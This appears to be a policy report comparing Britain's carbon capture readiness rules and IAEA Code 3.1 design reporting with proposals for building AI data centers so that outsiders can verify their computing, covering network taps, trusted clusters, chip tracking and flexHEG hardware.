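The owner of a new US reactor has to prove that its protections are in place before loading fuel. Britain's readiness requirement for large power stations is much lighter. Since 2009, developers have had to show that they could add carbon capture later, but no rule obliges them to add it. The requirement is old enough that there is a record of how it has worked.

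Carbon capture equipment separates carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust, and compressors push the gas through a pipeline to permanent storage deep underground. The equipment needs so much land that a station surrounded by other properties may never have room for it.

### Opposite incentives in the EU and Britain

Article 33 of the European Union's 2009 directive on carbon storage applies to new combustion plants of 300 megawatts or more. The operator must assess whether storage sites are available and whether transport and retrofitting are technically and economically feasible. If all these conditions are met, the authorities must ensure that the operator sets aside space for carbon capture equipment.

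An operator that finds capture too expensive therefore does not have to reserve land. According to an EU progress report carried by EU Monitor, 29 assessments in seven countries found capture economically infeasible. The operators may well have been right, but the exemption gave them a reason to reach that conclusion.

Britain reversed the incentive, giving developers a reason to find capture affordable. DECC's *Carbon Capture Readiness (CCR)* (2009), guidance from the energy ministry of the time, says that the government would refuse consent in England and Wales if a developer could not envisage any reasonable scenario in which capture would pay. A rule for AI facilities would likewise give a company a reason to favour one finding if the company's own study determined whether it had to provide for a protection.

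### What a British developer had to show

| Subject | What the applicant provided | What bound the owner later |
|---|---|---|
| Space | A site plan showing the capture equipment, compressors, chemical stores and pipeline exit | The owner had to keep the land available |
| Technical feasibility | A report naming a capture technology and showing no known barrier to it | The owner could choose another technology |
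| Transport | A corridor 1 kilometer wide for the first 10 kilometers, then up to 10 kilometers wide to the coast, and a route offshore | The owner could change the route |
| Storage | An offshore area with at least two suitable oil or gas fields or saltwater-bearing rock formations | The owner did not have to reserve any storage |
| Economics | Reasonable scenarios in which capture would pay within the station's life | The owner never had to update them |

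The land requirement was the only one an owner could breach. For a gas station of about 500 megawatts, DECC gives indicative dimensions of 170 by 140 meters for the generating equipment and 250 by 150 meters for the capture equipment, so the area reserved for capture is about 1.6 times as large as the generating area. The owner had to be able to clear the reserved land within two years, and could not offer it as replacement wildlife habitat or let it become a nature reserve through neglect.

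Owners also had to report within three months of opening and every two years after that. If new buildings blocked the pipeline route, the owner had to tell the government but was not in breach. Installing capture equipment would have required a separate consent.

In one application, Drax proposed two gas units, X and Y, for its power station in Yorkshire. The capture-readiness statement, which the Planning Inspectorate publishes, is based on using solvents called amines to absorb carbon dioxide from the exhaust. It covers the amount of carbon dioxide, the space for the equipment, an outline layout, and the effects on the turbines, steam supply, cooling and compressed air. The rule would have required Drax to keep the land free, but would not have required it to buy any capture equipment. Drax later dropped the project.

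Developers could also learn from earlier approvals. The *Spalding Energy Project Carbon Capture Readiness Assessment*, which the power company RWE published as evidence of precedent, has an appendix on previous British cases.

### The economic test

DECC suggested comparing the cost of electricity with and without capture at a range of carbon prices. Let K be the extra cost of capture, transport and storage per megawatt-hour. Let e₀ and e₁ be the tons of carbon dioxide emitted per megawatt-hour without and with capture. Capture is the cheaper choice once the carbon price exceeds

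K / (e₀ − e₁)

In a hypothetical case, capture cuts emissions from 0.35 to 0.04 tons per megawatt-hour and adds £31 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, so it pays if the carbon price is above £100 a ton. The applicant would then have to justify expecting a price that high at some point in the station's life. Government economists checked the argument, but a station may run for 25 years or more, and a forecast that far ahead is hard to refute.

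DECC did not require owners to reassess whether capture was affordable, because owners don't control carbon prices and the government can track those prices itself. That is fair to the owners, but it left nobody with a duty to notice when capture had become affordable.

The test was much harder for peaking plants to pass, because they run only when demand is high. Suppose £16 of the £31 pays for equipment at a station that runs 7,000 hours a year. If the station ran for only 1,000 hours, the same equipment would cost £112 per megawatt-hour, and the carbon price needed would rise to about £410.

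This probably explains why developers began proposing stations just below the limit. The UK Government and Welsh Government's *Decarbonisation Readiness* (2021) reports that seven units of 299 to 299.9 megawatts qualified for one auction of backup capacity. They made up about a quarter of the auction's new gas capacity. The cost of the paperwork is an unlikely reason, since the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Decarbonisation Readiness* (2023), a draft impact assessment, puts it at £25,000 to £35,000 for a large project. The assessment gives failure of the feasibility tests as a likelier explanation.

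The rule therefore affected what developers built, though not in the way the government wanted. Larger gas plants tend to be more efficient, so the limit may have raised emissions slightly. A rule for AI facilities above 100 megawatts could likewise lead developers to build a series of 99-megawatt sites.

### How many stations were approved, built and converted

The government does not appear to have published totals for these. According to the impact assessment, two to four projects a year had needed a capture-readiness assessment since 2018, which suggests 10 to 20 in the five years to 2022. Some of those may have been changes to earlier consents.

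Far fewer seem to have led to new stations. By 2023, new gas plants had won long-term contracts for about 6,000 megawatts in the Capacity Market, which pays generators to be available. Only about a quarter of that was in units of 300 megawatts or more, enough for at most five such units. Stations financed in other ways would add to the number. The UK Government's consultation response *Decarbonisation Readiness* (2024) mentions a "large number" of abandoned projects that already had planning consent, but not how many were capture-ready.

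Britain's first power station with carbon capture was not yet operating in October 2024, 15 years after the rule began, so no capture-ready station had been converted by then. None appears to have been converted since.

Most of the reasons have little to do with station design. When the rule began, nobody had demonstrated these capture technologies on a commercial scale. The government did not publish the terms of a subsidy contract for power stations with capture until November 2022. *Decarbonisation Readiness* (2023), the UK Government's consultation document, shows that the government was still working out how to regulate and finance the pipelines and storage. The EU assessments suggest that carbon prices were too low to pay for capture without a subsidy.

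Even an owner with a perfectly planned site would have had nowhere to send the captured carbon dioxide and no way to recover the cost, so the lack of conversions is weak evidence against the design rule. But the rule set no date for conversion, so it would not have required one even if the pipelines and subsidies had arrived.

### The 2026 replacement

England replaced the rule with "decarbonisation readiness" for permit applications submitted from February 28, 2026. The old requirements still applied in Wales and Scotland under the 2024 plans.

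| Subject | Rule from 2009 | Rule from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 300 megawatts or more | No 300-megawatt limit; covers most generating plants that need an environmental permit |
| Type of plant | New fossil fuel plants | Also biomass, waste and combined heat and power, and major refurbishments |
| Ways to comply | Carbon capture | Carbon capture or conversion to hydrogen |
| Approval | Planning consent | Environmental permit |
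| Economics, transport and storage | Officials assess the applicant's case | The operator certifies that it has reasonable grounds to think conversion feasible |
| Later reports | Every two years | Every two years |
| Date for conversion | None | None |

The readiness requirement applies to a refurbishment that costs more than half as much as a comparable new combustion plant, according to the guidance *Decarbonisation readiness in environmental permit applications*. An AI data center in England with its own gas turbines would probably need a readiness plan, though generators used only for on-site emergencies are exempt.

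Moving the check to the permit prevented developers from avoiding the new rule by reviving abandoned projects that already had planning consent. But the permit can come after planning consent, when the developer has already bought the land. The impact assessment acknowledges that developers must decide how much space they need before the Environment Agency, which issues the permits, confirms that it is enough. The government encourages developers to apply for planning consent and the permit at the same time.

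The new rule covers more plants, but its tests are less strict. In 2023 the government proposed that if an operator chose hydrogen for a plant opening from 2030, the plant must be able to burn pure hydrogen from its first day. The government dropped this deadline because suitable equipment might not be widely available, and the deadline could have prevented new plants from being built or favored small, inefficient ones. It also let operators certify the economics themselves because the cost of future technology was uncertain.

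However, the trade body Energy UK (2025) questioned whether operators needed such detailed engineering assessments just to show that nothing prevented conversion. One respondent to the 2023 consultation had instead complained that the tests were too simple to guarantee a later retrofit. The Environment Agency's *Consultation response* (2025) describes the final duty as providing and maintaining a plan to decarbonize.

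The government does not appear to have evaluated what the 2009 rule achieved. In its reviews, it identified problems with the size limit and the lack of a hydrogen option, but did not check whether approved sites could still be converted. The government must review the 2026 rule at least every five years, and these reviews are meant to cover whether the rule is meeting its objectives and whether officials should assess the economics again.

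### The case for an option nobody has used

Supporters of readiness rules can argue that they cost little. In case studies by the engineering firm AECOM, summarized in the impact assessment, the extra land cost less than 0.5 percent of the capital cost of a retrofit. For a hypothetical £500 million retrofit, that is less than £2.5 million. If a station without the land would have to be replaced, at £200 million more than the cost of the retrofit, reserving the land is worthwhile when the chance of conversion exceeds 1.25 percent. If the conversion were 20 years away, discounting at 7 percent would raise that threshold to about 5 percent.

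This is a strong argument for reserving land, because the owner may be unable to buy the neighboring field later at a reasonable price. It also explains why an unused option isn't proof of failure. The owner paid to be able to convert the plant if needed, as people pay for insurance.

The argument is weaker for a whole readiness program. The impact assessment estimates that the 2026 changes would cost £127 million over 25 years, almost all of it in fees and paperwork, and puts no monetary value on the benefits. The option to convert a station is also worth nothing if no pipeline will ever reach the site. The chance of conversion depends largely on what the government builds and subsidizes, which the station's designer can't control.

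A readiness label may also do harm by making a polluting station easier to approve. An early report from the Environment Agency recommended a formal capture-ready requirement partly to reassure the public that capture was a real future option. Respondents to the 2023 consultation warned that calling plants hydrogen-ready when they might never get hydrogen could prolong fossil fuel use. An AI company could similarly advertise a site as ready for strong security while the model weights there remained poorly protected.

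Better evidence could show whether capture readiness is a useful option or a formality. Inspectors could revisit approved stations and check whether the land is still clear and the pipeline corridor still open. Researchers could search planning records for cases where officials refused an application or made a developer enlarge a site. Once owners begin converting stations, researchers could also compare conversion costs at capture-ready sites with those at similar older ones.

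A deadline or trigger would make the option easier to enforce. Element Energy, in a study for the European Commission, describes proposed Australian standards that would have given power stations four years to implement a retrofit and seven to complete construction. Australia never brought them into force. A fixed date can arrive before the technology is ready, as Britain's abandoned hydrogen date shows. A trigger tied to an event, such as a pipeline opening within a set distance, would avoid that problem, but someone would need the authority to declare that it had happened.

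For an AI facility, the trigger might be a model passing a set level of dangerous capability. Britain allowed power companies two years just to clear the land, but the SL5 Task Force's target for the whole change is six months. Leaving empty space would therefore not be enough for slow work such as shielding. A regulator could test the quick steps, such as closing the network, by having the operator disconnect the site for a weekend and timing the disconnection.

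## Nuclear safeguards and data centers built for verification

Britain's capture-readiness rule reserves land for equipment that an owner may add later. Nuclear safeguards also start at the design stage, but they are meant to let outsiders check a facility. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, uses them to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They are separate from safety licensing. For more than 30 years, a rule called Code 3.1 has required states to tell the agency about a new facility once they decide to build it. Researchers have proposed AI data centers that outsiders could check in a similar way, but most of these proposals still need years of development.

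### When a state has to report a new facility

A state's safeguards agreement requires it to provide design information as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new facility. The deadlines are in a more detailed document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, which national legislatures do not have to ratify. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) explains that under the 1976 version of Code 3.1, a state normally had to submit design information at least 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. By then construction was nearly finished, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had too little time to plan its inspections.

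The agency's board therefore changed the code in 1992. The table summarizes the new deadlines, as given in the IAEA's model text, *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017).

| Stage | What the state provides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Preliminary design information | As soon as the state decides to build or to authorize construction |
| Design and construction | Further details | As the design develops |
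| Before construction | A questionnaire based on preliminary construction plans | 180 days before construction starts |
| Before operation | A questionnaire on the facility as built | 180 days before nuclear material arrives |
| Significant changes | The proposed change, then the finished work | On deciding to make the change, then soon after completing it |

The state must also describe existing facilities, including those already under construction, within 60 days of its safeguards agreement taking effect. It can mark information as confidential, and inspectors can examine some plans on its premises instead of taking copies. An AI company would probably want the same arrangement for the plans of a shielded hall.

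Under Code 3.1, the agency can question a design and visit the site, but it cannot stop a state from building.

### What inspectors can do with early plans

The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, Japan, shows why inspectors want to see plans early. It was designed to separate about 8 tons of plutonium a year from 800 tons of used reactor fuel. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A 1 percent measurement error at the plant would be 80 kilograms a year, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors can't rely on comparing what enters the plant with what leaves it.

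The agency and Japan planned the inspection system while the plant was still being designed and built. Instruments on the process tanks let inspectors track plutonium through the plant. Inspectors also compared pipes and tanks with the drawings before radiation made those areas inaccessible. Retrofitting such areas may be impossible once a plant is running.

Early visits also help inspectors find features that a builder has hidden, because pipes and fibers are easiest to spot before the walls are closed. An extra pipe could carry plutonium from a tank to an undeclared room, much as an extra fiber in an AI facility could carry data past a bandwidth cap.

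The agency's guidance on building safeguards into designs is voluntary. A state has to supply the plans, but its designers do not have to move a wall to give a camera a better view. They have a reason to cooperate if a poor layout would mean more interruptions from inspectors later. The benefit of planning for safeguards is probably largest at plants like Rokkasho, which process material in liquid form, and smaller at ordinary power reactors, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies.

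National law can place reporting duties directly on operators. Under draft rules from the UK government (2026), an operator that changed a nuclear facility's purpose would have to send the national regulator preliminary plans as soon as it decided on the change. A full questionnaire would be due at least 200 days before the work began. That is 20 days earlier than the IAEA's deadline for new construction, perhaps to give the regulator time to pass the information on.

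### Iran's acceptance and withdrawal

Iran agreed to the modified Code 3.1 in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In March 2007 it told the IAEA that it would return to the old version. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) explains the agency's view that neither side can change or suspend the Subsidiary Arrangements alone, and that Iran's failure to provide early plans was therefore inconsistent with them.

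The adviser found it difficult, however, to call this a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. The agreement's wording is broad, and the agency had accepted the old deadline for some 22 years before changing it. More than 60 states, which held little or no nuclear material, had not yet taken on a similar duty. The term "non-compliance" had no special legal definition, and using it did not oblige the board to act. Putting the deadline in a technical annex made it easier to update but also let Iran dispute how serious its refusal was.

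The adviser was firmer about inspections. Iran had refused inspectors access to a reactor under construction at Arak, arguing that a visit at that stage was unjustified under the old version of Code 3.1. But Code 3.1 only governs when a state must send its plans, and the main agreement gives inspectors a continuing right to check them.

### The disclosure of Fordow

On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Inspectors visited on October 26 and 27, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009). They examined every area, photographed the piping and took environmental samples. The plant matched the plans Iran had just supplied. It was to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but workers had not yet installed any.

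The inspection was a successful as-built check, but the notice had come late. Iran said it had begun the project in the second half of 2007, so under the modified code it reported the plant about two years late. Under the old version, Iran would have been early, because it expected to start operating in 2011 and the report would probably not have been due before mid-2010. Whether Iran had broken the rule depended on which version applied.

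The 2007 date was in doubt. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and other governments alleged that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. The agency said that Iran's declaration had reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared plants.

Iran replied that it needed a backup in case of a military attack on Natanz. Whatever Iran's real motive, a state that reports a site early may also be revealing a target. States could have the same worry about declaring AI facilities they consider vital to their defense.

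### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Iran applied the modified code again under its 2015 nuclear deal with world powers. It stopped on February 23, 2021, nearly three years after the United States left the deal. In a 2024 note circulated by the IAEA, Iran described the code as one of several voluntary measures under the deal, but the agency considers it a legal duty. The agency has the stronger case, since Iran accepted the code 12 years before the deal, but Iran can point out that the deal listed it among its commitments.

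Among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran does not apply the modified code, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026). The agency said the same in 2009. Iran has publicly announced plans for several new reactors without sending the agency early design information. That Iran is the only exception suggests that the rule is very widely accepted, though a state can accept it and still hide a plant.

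On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors visit the plant or see its design.

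IAEA inspectors have returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant but not to the sites bombed in 2025. The agency can't account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent needed for a bomb. In its June resolution, the IAEA's board (2026) stressed Iran's "legal obligation to implement modified Code 3.1". France, Germany, Britain and the United States complained that Iran was developing new facilities without implementing the code (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

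In September 2026, the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, 2026). On November 19, the four governments again pressed Iran to let inspectors back in, accusing it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

Iran's *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026) contends that nobody can judge the country's compliance without considering the attacks, and that Iran did not start the suspension of inspections. This is partly right, because the agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons. But Iran stopped applying the modified code more than four years before the first attack in 2025, so the attacks do not explain that decision.

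### Syria's undeclared reactor

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. Syria never reported the building to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors first visited in June 2008, after Syria had cleared the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor, and its board found Syria in non-compliance, partly for failing to provide design information. Syria maintained that it was a non-nuclear military site.

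The modified code made it easier to condemn Syria for not reporting its reactor, because under the old wording Syria could have argued that no report was due until 180 days before the fuel arrived. But the reactor was not discovered through the rule. A reporting duty gives inspectors early access to the facilities that a state declares, while finding undeclared ones depends on intelligence, satellite images and people willing to talk.

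### How outsiders could check an AI data center

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but counting chips is not enough to verify what an AI facility is doing, because the facility looks much the same whether it is training a permitted model or a forbidden one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that an operator's declared computing is what the operator says it is, and that there is no undeclared large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips running for several months.

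Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of the models they train. An inspection could combine several of the devices that Baker and colleagues describe:

1. The operator declares each job, including its code, data and resulting model.
2. Network taps, devices attached to the cables between chips, record data that the chips exchange.
3. A trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both countries can physically secure, repeats parts of the job and compares the results with the records.
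4. Power meters and other sensors estimate how much computing the hall did in total, to see whether the declared jobs account for all of it.

The trusted cluster can be small because it only needs to repeat a random sample. If the operator has falsified a fraction f of the job and inspectors repeat n random pieces, their chance of catching at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the pieces are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. In a job with 100,000 pieces, that is 0.3 percent of the work. This assumes that a false piece always fails the comparison, which nobody can yet guarantee. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem.

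The final step limits how much computing an operator can hide. In a hypothetical example, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the sensors have a margin of error of 5 percent, the operator could hide 360,000 chip-hours a month. A forbidden training run of 10 million chip-hours would then take 28 months in secret. But if 20 such sites could train one model together, the run would take about six weeks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider advances in training across sites one of the main difficulties for verification. Thiergart later co-wrote the SL5 Standard.

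Scher and Thiergart also describe simpler checks. Inspectors could visit a data center, count its chips and install security cameras to make sure none are removed. With cameras at every entrance, inspectors would not have to repeat the full count at each visit. These measures would keep the chips available for other checks, but would not reveal what the chips compute.

Another approach is to limit the data that chips can exchange. For example, chips could be placed in groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and slow ones to everything else. A slow connection can carry the text that users send and receive, but it can't easily carry the updates that chips exchange during training. If each update were 2 terabytes, sending one at 100 megabits a second would take 44 hours, and sending 100,000 would take about 500 years. If the groups needed to exchange updates only once every 500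 steps, the total would fall to about a year. The right limit therefore depends on training methods, which keep improving.

### Chips with built-in guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which puts the checks next to the AI chip by sealing the chip and a second processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All data entering or leaving the chip passes through this "guarantee processor", which can encrypt the data and sign statements about what the chip has done.

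Each guarantee processor would record its own chip's share of the computing in a training run. The processors would combine these records and sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit, without disclosing the exact total, the model or the data. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase the secret key that makes the signatures credible, and could also destroy the chip.

The same hardware could enforce rules, such as by blocking large jobs that lack a license or letting a model run only on approved chips. Either the owner alone or a group of states together could control these rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processors might have to install new firmware every three months or else disable the chip. This would keep security updates current, but whoever controlled the updates could halt a country's AI facilities by withholding them.

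### What has to be planned before construction

The table compares the mechanisms. The entries on early design are partly inferences from how each device works.

| Mechanism | Can an existing site add it? | What early design could provide | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Yes, if the operator grants access | Fewer entrances to watch | Inspectors could start immediately |
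| Network taps | Some versions | Cables that inspectors can reach and trace | Devices and analysis need development; the strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power sensors and a trusted cluster | Yes | A secure room and separately metered circuits | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Probably, with minor changes | Cabling laid out in separate groups | Close to existing technology |
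| FlexHEG | One version | Space for enclosures in the racks | Less than two years to design and test that version |
| Security features inside chips | Only by replacing insecure chips | A specification before the operator orders chips | Some features are common; stronger ones need research |

Most of these measures depend more on the chips and cables than on the building, and a government could require better chips at the next replacement. For the building, a readiness requirement would probably be enough. Repeating 0.3 percent of the work at a 100-megawatt site would take roughly 0.3 megawatts, or about three typical AI racks. A developer could reserve a room for those racks and their security equipment at little cost. Without that room, an operator might later have to give up part of a working hall.

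The technology that would go in the reserved room is not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that operators determined to cheat could get around the chip-based and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they studied need years of development. In November 2024, they estimated that a flexHEG design would take less than two years once someone starts serious work on it.

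Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that governments could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors inside a data center can do much of what a perfect chip would do remotely. Baker and colleagues also consider staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers relatively simple to set up. None of these measures needs a special building, so a government that wanted verification quickly would start with access rights for inspectors and protection for staff.

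Companies may develop some of the hardware for their own security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks security needs with help from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. Protecting models and data while chips are using them came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for model weights came eighth. Petrie and colleagues expected US export controls to add to the demand, citing a January 2025 framework that set security conditions for some foreign data centers. The government withdrew that framework in May 2025, so more of the demand may have to come from companies' own security needs.

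### Leaks, secret sites and rival chipmakers

An AI company that spends heavily on closing its network has good reason to distrust a network tap, a device that reads the traffic between its chips. The tap gives spies a new target, and a foreign inspector could be a spy. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. They recommend vetting the devices thoroughly, tightly restricting their functions, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

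A limit on the inspectors' output would also help. If the trusted cluster could send out only 10 kilobytes a day, leaking a 2-terabyte model would take about 550,000 years. As with the bandwidth cap, small secrets could still leak, so people would have to examine each report before release. The cluster must also hold the data it checks, so its room needs protection at least as strong as the rest of the site. The SL5 Standard's closed network would have to include that room from the start or gain another connection later.

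The nuclear cases strengthen the objection that a cheating state would use a secret site. Taps don't help at a data center that inspectors don't know about. Because finding hidden data centers may be difficult, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would start with the factories' output and existing stocks, then check that every chip reached a monitored site. Unlike a Code 3.1 declaration, this method does not depend on the state reporting the building.

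Chip tracking would have to be very accurate, however. If a country had a million AI chips and inspectors could not find 2 percent of them, the missing 20,000 would be enough for the large-scale computing that Baker and colleagues want to detect. Smuggling and sales made before tracking began would increase the number of chips unaccounted for. Finding hidden sites would still depend on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, as it does with nuclear programs.

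A state could also declare its sites and then refuse entry. Baker and colleagues, citing nuclear practice, suggest that others could then presume a violation. Iran's case is less clear-cut, because the International Atomic Energy Agency has said that it can't rule out diversion, which is weaker than finding that it occurred, and the agency's members still disagree about what should follow. An AI agreement would need to specify in advance the consequence of refusing entry.

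Rival governments would also have to trust the hardware. Neither China nor the United States has much reason to believe a signed statement from a chip the other made. Petrie and colleagues propose making the guarantee processor's design fully open, so that each side can examine it, and letting each side monitor its production. A factory could still depart from the published design, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design among the unsolved research problems.

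Sampling would help only if any tampering were widespread. If one chip in 100 had a hidden weakness, scanning 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If one in 1,000 had it, the chance would be only 26 percent. External taps and sensors avoid part of this problem, because both countries can build and inspect them without trusting the maker of the AI chip. They are also the devices most likely to benefit from a building with accessible cables and a spare secure room.
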